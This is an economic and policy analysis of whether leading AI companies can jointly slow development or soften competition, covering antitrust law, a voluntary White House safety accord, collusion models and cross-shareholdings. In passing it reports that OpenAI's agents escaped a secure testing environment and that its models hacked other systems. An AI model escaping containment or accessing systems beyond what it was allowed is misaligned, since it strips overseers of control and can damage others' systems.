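The effect of a refusal depends on which company refuses. Suppose a company will slow down only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that all its serious rivals will too, and it thinks each rival independently has an 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them slow down is 51% with three rivals and 41% with four, so with four the company keeps racing. If one company openly refuses and the others consider it a serious rival, the chance falls to zero. If they think it is too far behind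 to overtake them, they can slow down without it.

### The antitrust problem

Even the willing companies might have broken the law by agreeing on a pace. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, including many agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering any justification. According to an article in Lawfare, a pause might fall into this category if it was in effect a detailed agreement about when companies would release products.

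A pause is more likely to last if the companies have agreed what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but those details also make it look more like a cartel. Wanting to make AI safer may not be a legal defense. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The court held that a group of competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition was harmful.

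*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already warned that fear of antitrust law might discourage AI companies even from testing safety together and sharing information. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Both could be right, because a company can let evaluators in on its own, but a shared limit on the pace of development requires companies to agree.

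On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those chatbots in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that a coordinated slowdown reduces the value of subscriptions. They cite the July statement and the executives' replies to Amodei as evidence of coordination. They accept that a company may slow down by itself or ask Congress for an exemption, but say it may not replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

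There is no public sign of a ruling so far. The plaintiffs would have to show that the executives agreed to something more definite than the general idea of slowing down. Public praise for an essay that sets no pace is weaker evidence of such an agreement than a shared timetable would be. If no company slowed down, subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything.

The companies had no exemption that would let them set a pace together, and one seemed unlikely. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The term "moat-digging" implies that they wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. Trump also rejected calls for stricter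 regulation, which could have set a pace for all the companies, and said it could bankrupt them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, it is a set of voluntary commitments, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls:

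1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

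None of the four limits the pace of development. A company might delay a model to fix a problem, but it could also spend more to fix it without slowing down. The six also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could eventually include rules that affect pace.

The signatories wrote, "We believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This view is much closer to Zuckerberg's and Huang's position than to Amodei's second step. It also fits antitrust law, which lets each company restrain itself. Six very different companies could sign because none had to make a sacrifice that depended on what the others did. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices.

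Trump called the accord "morally binding", although it creates no legal duty. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". In contrast, Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

### Amodei's outline for a law

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Three would help outsiders see what a company is doing by requiring it to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two would restrict how fast it could develop AI, through a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a broader pacing policy. He wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

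A law could remove two of the obstacles from September. Companies would face less antitrust risk by obeying a law than by making a private agreement, and the law would also bind companies like Meta that had refused to join. But Congress would have to choose a limit, which the companies themselves had not agreed on, while the president opposed strict regulation. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue unless their own government acted.

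### Did any company slow down?

Several companies delayed a model or paused training in 2026, but none is known to have done so as part of a joint slowdown. The government caused some of the delays. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These decisions affected who could use a finished model, but did not necessarily slow research on the next one.

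OpenAI first paused training after the Hugging Face incident, before Amodei proposed a joint plan. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure testing environment. OpenAI made both pauses in response to its own accidents. Meta, the developer that refused to coordinate, described the longest voluntary delay of any of these companies.

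The companies kept launching products. On the day of the accord, OpenAI introduced a personal assistant and other tools meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Meta announced Muse Wonder in October. Frequent launches do not rule out a slowdown, since a company could release existing work while training new models more slowly. To measure a slowdown, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each company used for training, how quickly its unreleased models improved, and how fast both would have grown without the September proposals. The companies do not publish enough to make this comparison, so there is no public evidence that the proposals measurably slowed any of them.

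### Which differences predicted who would agree

The table compares the companies' circumstances with the positions their leaders took in September.

| Company | Main revenue | Legal public mission | Founder control | Standing in the race | Position on a joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage charges and subscriptions | Yes | Founders jointly have 50.1% of votes since November | Among the leaders | Amodei proposed it |
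| OpenAI | Subscriptions and business sales | Yes | None | Among the leaders | Altman in favour |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | No | Founders have about 51% of votes | Among the leaders | Hassabis in favour |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's launches and satellite internet | No | Musk has most votes | Behind the leaders | Musk in favour |
| Meta | Advertising | No | Zuckerberg has about 61% of votes | Behind the leaders | Zuckerberg against |
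| Nvidia | Chips | No | None | Supplies the others | Huang against |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | No | None | Has its own models and a stake in OpenAI | Nadella for pacing, against control by a few |

Revenue correctly predicts Nvidia's position, because a slowdown could reduce demand for its chips. It is a worse predictor for Google and Meta, which both depend on advertising but ended up on opposite sides. This may be because advertising mainly affects the price a company wants to charge for AI, whereas its position on the pace of development depends more on whether its current models already sell well. Google was already selling Gemini subscriptions and cloud services, while Meta was still trying to catch up.

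A narrower version of the revenue explanation fits all six clear cases. The four companies whose leaders supported a slowdown all sell subscriptions to a leading chatbot, which is why the subscribers sued those same four. The two opponents, Meta and Nvidia, earn nearly all their money in other ways. But a pattern like this is easy to find after seeing the result. A characteristic that singled out two of the six companies at random would have a 1 in 15 chance of matching the two opponents. Someone who tried five independent characteristics of this kind would have about a 29% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck.

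Both companies with a legal public mission supported the slowdown, but so did two of the four without one. Even if missions had no effect, there would be a 40% chance that the four supporters included both companies with missions, so the result is very weak evidence that missions made a difference.

Founder control does not predict which side a company takes, because Musk and Zuckerberg both control their companies and disagreed. It may affect whose opinion becomes the company's position. Meta AI's chief scientist and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, both signed the July statement, but Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown two months later. The two signers may have agreed with him, since wanting tools for a slowdown is consistent with opposing one now, but if they disagreed, they could not outvote him.

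Google's position is also less certain than the table suggests. Hassabis spoke as co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, and has no special voting rights in Alphabet. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the accord, which does not require a slower pace. Comparing Hassabis with Zuckerberg partly means comparing a scientist who leads a laboratory with a chief executive who controls a whole company.

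Position in the race could explain why the three leading companies differed from Meta, but not why Musk supported a slowdown when SpaceXAI was behind. Among the companies that develop models, the earlier beliefs of the people who run them best match the positions they took. Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all warned about extreme risks by 2023, whereas Zuckerberg had dismissed such warnings in 2017. These beliefs came before the dispute, so nobody adopted them to justify a position in it. But while a leader's past statements are bound to be a good guide to his later ones, they may be a poor guide to whether he would delay a profitable model.

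### Publicity, advantage and belief

Supporting a slowdown could be good publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI had just been responsible for an alarming incident. Altman, Musk and Hassabis risked little by praising Amodei's essay because the praise did not commit them to a particular pace. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems.

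But supporters also took risks. Amodei angered the administration, and all four companies faced a lawsuit within a week. Altman said OpenAI would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might have been expensive, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it could wait without running out of money.

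Commercial advantage is another possible motive. A slowdown that preserved the companies' current order would benefit the leaders, and the phrase "moat-digging" expresses this suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A sincere proposal might include the same promise, since companies are more likely to accept a slowdown if they can keep their lead.

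Being behind could also explain Meta's refusal. In a sharply critical article, *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, Barmann (2026) says Zuckerberg does not want anything to stop Meta from catching up. Yet a company that is behind could gain from a limit that applied only to the most advanced models, because it could keep improving while the leaders waited. Musk may have expected such a limit, or he may simply have been worried about AI. Zuckerberg may also believe what he says about market forces. In late September he was still arguing that companies could pause by themselves and that demand would push them to make their models safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

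Sincere belief and self-interest favor the same position for most of these leaders, so it is impossible to tell from their statements which one motivates them. A better test would be an offer that a company could verify and that would cost it money, such as an agreement among the leading companies to each cap the computing power they used for training, with outside evaluators checking. A company that wanted only publicity would look for a reason to refuse. Nobody made such an offer in 2026, and antitrust law gave even a willing company a good reason to be cautious.

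### Open talks and tacit restraint

Amodei tried to coordinate openly. He published a plan, asked other companies to join and wanted them to talk to each other. Companies that collude tacitly do none of these things. But the AI executives mostly had to rely on public statements, much like the unequal pairs of students in the experiment by Harrington and colleagues who could announce prices but not chat. Like those pairs, the executives moved in the same direction without settling on a common term, though the comparison is loose because the students could announce actual prices.

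The companies came closest to tacit coordination on embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI said the same day that it would follow. The two did not have to negotiate a number or divide the cost, and everyone could see what Anthropic had promised. Companies may be able to copy each other's simple, visible safety measures even when they can't agree on a limit on the pace of development. However, Altman thought embedded evaluators were a good idea in themselves, so OpenAI might have committed to them even if it expected no reward or retaliation from Anthropic.

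The companies' failure to agree on a pace is weak evidence about whether they could keep prices high. All four companies that the subscribers sued would gain from higher subscription prices, and each would see a rival's public price cut within hours. They would not need a waiver, an evaluator or a definition of dangerous progress to keep prices high. Nor would they need these to offer little to people who can no longer find work, since each could wait for another to be more generous first. Either kind of restraint would probably not begin with an essay, and outsiders might see only a series of ordinary business decisions.

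## How unlike companies can still hold back together

Companies that want different prices, or a different pace of development, can restrain competition without agreeing on a price or pace. They might serve separate customers, compensate each other through contracts, retaliate in other markets or follow whoever raises prices first. They may also share interests, such as low taxes, that they can pursue together without an enforced agreement.

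### Keeping to separate customers

In the example market, a company that earned 40 per user from advertising would not share customers equally with one that relied on subscriptions, no matter how patient the advertising company was. Suppose instead that half the potential users want AI at home, half want it at work, and only home users see advertisements. At a price of P, each group contains 50 − P/2 users, and each user still costs 20 to serve.

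If the companies shared both groups equally, the advertising company would earn at most 1,300 per period. It would earn 1,600 in a price war, because it could charge home users just under 20 and still profit from the advertisements. But if it kept all the home users, it would charge them 40 and earn 1,800, while the subscription company would charge people at work 60 and earn 800.

The advertising company could gain 800 once by taking the work users, but would lose 200 in every later period. To hold back, it therefore needs a discount factor of at least 800/1,000, or 0.80, while the subscription company needs only 0.43. The companies can sustain a restraint by dividing the customers, which they could not do by sharing them, and neither has to know which price the other prefers.

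Companies that divide home and business customers between them must keep the two groups apart, or people at work will buy the cheaper home plan. Each company must also expect the other to stay out of its market. Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, doubts that firms could reach an understanding about unequal market shares without talking. An existing division may be easier to continue than a new one is to create, because staying put is an obvious focal point. But Ivaldi and colleagues warn that companies are unlikely to hold back where customers benefit from using the same service as everyone else. In such markets, a company that enters its rival's market may win it permanently.

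The leading American AI companies don't seem to have divided customers among themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both sell to businesses, and both cut prices in 2026. The split between American and Chinese companies is clearer, since they mostly stay out of each other's home markets, but government rules and security fears explain much of that.

### Payments in kind

In 1980, two American companies that prepared law graduates for the bar exam agreed to divide their market. One stopped competing in Georgia, and the other stayed out of the rest of the country. Under the agreement, the company that kept Georgia paid its former rival at least $100 per student. It raised the price of its course from $150 to over $400. The US Supreme Court ruled the agreement unlawful in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990).

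AI companies could make such payments less openly, through shares on generous terms, cheap computing power or a cut of revenue. Suppose that the advertising company again earns 40 from every user. It serves the whole market at a price of 40, earns 3,600 per period and pays the subscription company an amount x at the end of each period to stay out. In a price war it would earn 3,200 and its rival nothing. It could refuse to pay, which would save x once but start the war, so it keeps paying only if

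x ≤ 400δ.

The subscription company could earn 1,200 once by undercutting, so it stays out only if

x ≥ 1,200(1 − δ).

Both conditions can hold when δ is at least 0.75. At that threshold, x is 300, or 5 for each of the 60 users. If the payment were part of a court-enforceable hosting contract, the advertising company could not stop paying, and the threshold would fall to 0.67. Miklós-Thal's results on side payments are consistent with this.

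Contracts can also give companies new ways to punish each other. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a firm can punish a partner by investing less in a joint venture. They add that telephone companies, which must connect each other's calls, could keep prices high by charging each other high fees for those connections. This would work even if they never expected to deal with each other again.

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said afterward that it had also limited how large a model Microsoft could train. The partnership gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's models and a share of its revenue. The revised contract let Microsoft pursue AGI alone and kept the revenue share. This shows that very different companies can trade restraint for something else of value. But this was a formal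 contract between an investor and a start-up, and Microsoft gave up the restraint once it wanted to compete.

Other deals are harder to interpret. Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and The Information has reported that OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips. These deals would make sense even if the companies were competing fully, because Google earns money from its chips and the others need them. They would look more like side payments if Google charged far below the market rate, or could end a contract when the customer cut prices or trained models faster, but no such terms are publicly known.

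### Meeting in several markets

Multi-market contact means that the same firms compete in several markets at once. A firm that deviates then risks retaliation in all of them, but it can also deviate in all of them. Contact helps firms cooperate when the markets differ, but not when two identical firms meet in two identical markets, because the gain from deviating and the loss from retaliation both double.

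In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms are alone in one market and face a third firm in another. Collusion yields a total profit of π per period in each market. On its own, the first market needs a discount factor of 1/2 and the second needs 2/3. The third firm will hold back if it gets a share of 1 − δ in the second market, which leaves δ for the other two to split. Each of them then earns π/2 in the first market and δπ/2 in the second. If one deviates, it will do so in both markets, since it expects punishment in both, and earn 2π once. It holds back when

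(π/2 + δπ/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ 2π,

which simplifies to 1 + δ ≥ 4(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 3/5. (One sentence of the report misprints this as 5/12, which is too low even for the first market alone.)

At a discount factor of 0.60, the third firm gets 40% of the second market and the other two get 30% each. For each of those two, holding back in the second market is worth 0.75π, while deviating is worth π. In the first market, holding back is worth 1.25π and deviating is worth π, so the surplus of 0.25π there exactly offsets the shortfall in the second market.

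Competing in more than one market can also offset differences between firms. Suppose two firms compete in two markets where customers will pay 10. Each firm has a unit cost of 2 in one market and 4 in the other, and their lower-cost markets are different. If the firms split each market equally, they need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to hold back in either market alone, but only 0.58 to hold back in both together. If each firm instead serves only the market where its costs are lower, they need 0.50, the same as identical firms.

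Ivaldi and colleagues cite two studies as evidence for the effect of contact across markets. William Evans and Ioannis Kessides found higher fares on US air routes where the airlines also competed on many other routes. Philip Parker and Lars-Hendrik Röller found that such contact helped explain high prices in American mobile phone markets with only two sellers.

Among AI companies, Google and Microsoft have the most contact of this kind, because they also compete in cloud computing, office software and search. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from AI, so they resemble the third firm in the example. With two such specialists in the second market, the threshold is 0.67, compared with 0.75 for four firms that meet nowhere else. But each specialist would need a third of the AI market, leaving Google and Microsoft with a sixth each. Google would also have to be willing to start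 a price war in office software if Microsoft cut the price of an AI model. There is no public sign that either company has linked its markets in this way or would give up so much of the AI market.

### Following a leader

Prices might also rise one step at a time. In Harrington's theory, each firm knows that the others will at least match a price rise, up to some ceiling, and that competition will return if any firm doesn't. They don't know who will raise prices next, or by how much. Harrington argues that firms can develop such expectations without talks that would break the law, for instance through public announcements. In one such case, the US Federal Trade Commission objected to remarks that the chief executive of U-Haul, a truck rental company, had made while announcing its earnings.

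The leader loses customers until its rivals match the rise. Suppose that each of two firms has no costs and sells 60 − 2p + q units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. If they compete, both charge 20 and earn 800 per period. They would earn the most, 900 each, if both charged 30. A firm that expects its rival to match a rise one period later will stop leading at

p = 60/(3 − δ).

With a discount factor of 0.90, the leader stops raising the price at about 28.6, although the firms could sustain 30 if they had agreed on it. As the price approaches 30, another increase adds almost nothing to later profits but still loses the leader some sales today. With a discount factor of 0.50, the leader stops at 24, whereas an agreed price could reach 29.4.

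Harrington proves more generally that the price falls short of the best one the firms could sustain, though the shortfall may be small for patient firms. In the example, each firm earns 898 at a price of 28.6, almost the full 900, so customers would gain little from the firms' failure to talk.

The firms in this theory differ only in patience, which causes little trouble because the most patient firm can lead. Differences in revenue would cause more trouble. A company that earned enough from advertising to prefer a price of 40 would not follow a rival to one of 60.

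AI companies have followed each other's prices. OpenAI began charging $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus in February 2023. Anthropic chose the same price for Claude Pro that September, and in February 2024 Google charged $19.99 for its equivalent. Twenty dollars is an obvious focal point, but matching it does not prove restraint, because the companies can still compete through better models and larger usage limits. They have also followed each other to lower prices. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced an $8 plan in the United States, and Google launched one there for $7.99 later that month.

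Following a leader works less well for slowing development, because a company that trained its models more slowly might wait months to learn whether the others had done the same. A longer wait has the same effect as a lower discount factor, so the leader would take only a small first step.

### Interests that all the companies share

Companies can sometimes hold back without any threat of retaliation. A company that would rather not pay a new tax gains nothing by campaigning for one while its rivals stay silent. The gain from deviating, G, in the condition δL/(1 − δ) ≥ G is then zero or negative, so even a company that cared nothing about the future would hold back. The same applies to strict liability for accidents, or to a law giving the public a claim on AI profits. Companies that disagree about price and pace could all oppose these measures without monitoring each other.

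AI companies could even plan their opposition together. In a 1961 case between railroads and trucking companies, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not stop competitors from jointly asking the government for laws that favour them. So AI companies can hire the same lobbyists to fight a tax, even though they cannot legally agree on a subscription price.

The companies' interests diverge on the details of a tax. A charge on each token would fall heavily on Anthropic, which mainly sells usage. A tax on profits would fall on Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia but spare a company that was losing money. Each company therefore has a reason to support whichever tax its rivals would pay. A company may also support a tax to win goodwill, especially if the tax is unlikely to pass.

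### Proposals for sharing the gains of automation

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta propose different things for people who lose work to AI. If they had a common position against the public's claims, their proposals should be similar.

OpenAI published a paper with its proposals in April 2026. The Decoder lists a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay. The paper also treats access to AI as a basic need, like literacy or electricity. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes the wealth fund as a way to spread ownership when wealth goes mainly to those who "own the robots".

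In July, Sam Altman suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's 5% would be worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation given in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half, and that no legal mechanism existed for a public stake. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable.

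A public stake would not make up for weaker competition. In the worked example of a market with only subscriptions, raising the price from 20 to 60 costs users 2,400 and earns the companies 1,600. A 5% stake would return 80 of the companies' gain to the public, and a 50% stake 800. A stake would also give the government a financial reason to tolerate high prices.

Anthropic (2026) sorts its proposals by how high unemployment rises. At about 5%, it would insure workers against a fall in wages and give every American an investment account, which shares in AI companies could help fund. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and support rules that slow job losses, provided the rules bind every company. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, Anthropic thinks a basic income or levies on AI use might become necessary, but it says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".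 The headline of Huamani (2026), *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*, therefore overstates what the company has offered.

Google concentrates on information and skills. Wall's *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition* lists 24 bills that the company endorses, grouped under measuring AI's economic effects, teaching people to use it and encouraging its adoption. Axios' *Inside Google's AI jobs push* (2026) notes that unions instead want more bargaining power and protection for workers.

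Microsoft also emphasises keeping people in work. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that "if the world's people don't have jobs, then neither do we", according to GeekWire's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith*. This reflects the company's business, since employers buy much of its software for their staff.

Mark Zuckerberg rejects the idea that most jobs will disappear. Fore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an 'abundance of jobs'*, reports that he expects people to invent new kinds of work, though he accepts there may be a "difficult period" if automation outpaces training. He distrusts plans that rely on a powerful institution to provide for everyone, and would rather give people AI of their own. Axios reports in *Zuckerberg* (2026) that Meta is again publishing some open-weight models. People without work could use these for free if they had a computer that could run them, but they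 would still need money for rent.

The table compares each company's main idea with the money it has committed.

| Company | Main idea | Own money committed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public wealth fund and higher taxes on capital and AI profits | Research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models |
| Anthropic | Investment accounts, then income support that grows with unemployment | An initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy |
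| Google | Better data and training | A $120 million fund for AI education and training |
| Microsoft | Training for better jobs | $4 billion over five years to help people adapt to AI, partly as its own technology |
| Meta | Wide access to AI, and new kinds of work | $115 million to train data-centre technicians |

OpenAI and Anthropic are willing to discuss taxes on AI companies or partial public ownership of them, Google and Microsoft mainly want to prepare people for work, and Meta doubts that there will be mass unemployment. These differences suggest that the five companies have not all decided to oppose the public's claims.

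They are much more alike in what they pay for. None of the money in the table would provide a lasting income to people who lose their jobs. Much of it also benefits the company that spends it, because training creates users for Google and Microsoft, and graduates of Meta's five-week course are guaranteed a job at one of its data centres. The sums are also small relative to the companies' other spending. Meta's $115 million is about 0.3% of what it spent on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's $200 million is about 0.3% of its computing commitments that fall due in the 12 months after September.

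The more generous offers depend on everyone taking part. Altman's plan covers all the leading companies, and Anthropic argues that a company that acts alone to slow job losses "simply cedes the market" to the others. That concern is reasonable, but if each company waits for a law that binds its rivals, people without work will get no more than if the companies had colluded.

None of this shows that the companies are colluding. AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, so they have little reason to start paying for it, and income support is normally a government's job. Their response when Congress considers a specific tax or public stake will be better evidence than their proposals. In Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026), Smith recalled that some companies called for social media legislation in the past decade and then opposed nearly every bill. AI companies could do the same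 without discussing it, since each would only need its own objection to the bill.

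## How the companies could become more alike

At the start of 2026, ChatGPT carried no advertisements, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies. By December, OpenAI was selling advertising in dozens of countries, SpaceX and Anthropic had gone public, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia owned parts of Anthropic. Such changes could remove some obstacles to agreeing to hold back. But companies that become more alike may also compete harder, because they want the same customers.

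### Sources of revenue

OpenAI launched its advertising business in February 2026. By October, the business covered 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Its annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in August to $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

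A rate measured during the busiest shopping days of the year may not last. Even if it did, it would come to about $2.50 a year for each weekly user of ChatGPT, whereas Meta earned about $17 per daily user in a single quarter. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies complained in August about poor results. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes advertising as "one pillar" of the company's business, alongside subscriptions, sales to businesses and usage charges.

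In the example market, two companies prefer the same price only if they earn the same amount per user from advertising. Advertising in ChatGPT is making OpenAI more like Google and Meta in this respect, which could settle a disagreement with them about price but create one with Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic said Claude would stay free of advertisements, and that it would explain its reasons if it ever changed this policy.

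Google has moved in the opposite direction, from advertising towards selling to businesses. Its cloud division sells Gemini to many of the companies that Anthropic wants as customers. Meta has barely started. It still gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, and the rest from headsets, business messaging and other products.

AI companies are also starting to make their own chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already do, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing one with Broadcom. A company that stops paying Nvidia's profit margin has lower costs than rivals that still pay it, so this shift will make the companies less alike until most of them have their own chips. Nvidia also publishes models, but it does so to sell chips, so it competes with the AI companies without sharing their interest in high prices for models.

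### Stock-market listings

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in November, which raised about $94 billion, nearly all of which went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). Business partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing that Anthropic already had about $131 billion. Its rivals now have more reason to believe that it could survive a long price war. OpenAI is the only one of the seven American companies without listed shares or a listed parent, and Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expects it to list in 2027.

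Listed companies in the United States publish their results every quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. If Anthropic slowed its research for safety, investors would see the cost within months. When John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a 2005 paper, 78% said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings. An executive who thinks this way might cut safety research in a bad quarter.

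Anthropic's investors cannot outvote its founders, but they can sell their shares, which could lower the share price. That would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and hurt employees who own shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's legal duty to the public. Mowshowitz thinks the IPO filing was written to make Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company, with only brief mentions of the risk of human extinction. If Anthropic comes to behave like the company it describes to investors, its mission will influence its decisions less.

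Index funds buy shares in every company in a stock-market index, and they don't sell them over a company's mission. They also own shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, so they gain little when one AI company takes customers from another and would gain if all of them kept prices high. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that this kind of shared ownership had raised US air fares by 3% to 7%, but other economists re-examined the data and found no such effect. Index funds should have less influence at Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, where founders control the votes. Index funds also have a reason to favour caution in AI development, because they own shares in banks, airlines and hospitals that an AI accident could damage.

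Quarterly reports probably do more to help companies watch each other. Anthropic's rivals could see from its filing how much revenue it had lost to price cuts and how much computing power it had promised to buy. Executives also discuss prices publicly when they announce results, which is how the head of U-Haul drew the attention of US regulators.

### Shares in each other

The largest technology companies now own parts of the AI developers they compete with.

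Amazon and Google were set to own nearly 30% of Anthropic after its IPO, according to the final prospectus figures in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $10 billion in Anthropic, as much as Google did in its latest purchase. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, but later share sales have probably reduced that stake. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI supplied about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

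| Investor | Stake | Other income from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion for computing by July 2033 |
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic, and notes that could raise it to 23.6% | At least $110 billion for computing by April 2036 |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and a smaller stake in Anthropic | $10 billion from OpenAI in one quarter |
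| Nvidia | $10 billion of Anthropic shares bought in November 2026, less than 1% of the company | Chip sales |

A stake in a rival can weaken a company's incentive to compete with it, even if the stake brings no control. Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Microsoft does not control OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board, as Pritchard (2026) notes in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*. But for every dollar of profit that Gemini takes from Claude, Google loses about 13 cents through its Anthropic shares.

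Suppose two companies sell the same product at the same cost, and the first owns a fraction s of the second. If the first has a share α of the customers, it receives α of the joint profit directly and s(1 − α) through its stake. By undercutting, it would take the whole profit once and earn nothing afterward. It therefore holds back when

(α + s(1 − α)) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1.

If the first company's stake in the second, s, is 0.134, the size of Google's stake, and the two split the customers evenly, the first company's critical discount factor falls from 0.50 to 0.43. The second company has no stake in the first and still needs 0.50, so the agreement is no easier to sustain unless the first company gives up some customers to the second. Doing so can lower the threshold to (1 − s)/(2 − s), or 0.46. If each company owned 13.4% of the other, they could keep the even split and would need only 0.42.

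The effect is less clear when companies choose how much to produce. In *Asymmetric Passive Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion*, Pal and Petrakis study two companies with equal costs and unequal stakes in each other. Their formulas can be applied to the market in the worked example, without advertising. If neither company owns any of the other, each serves 26.7 users and the price is 46.7. If the first owns 13.4% of the second, the first serves 24.2 users, the second serves 27.9, and the price rises to 47.9, even though the companies are still competing.

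Because competition is milder, a return to it is also a weaker punishment. Without any stakes, the companies need a discount factor of at least 0.53 to collude. The one-sided stake raises this to 0.54 if they split the extra profit from collusion equally, and lowers it to 0.52 if they divide it in proportion to what each earns under competition. Pal and Petrakis also report that earlier models give conflicting results. In Yang and Zheng's model, where firms have unequal costs, a larger stake makes collusion harder if the larger firm holds it, as is the case with Google and Amazon.

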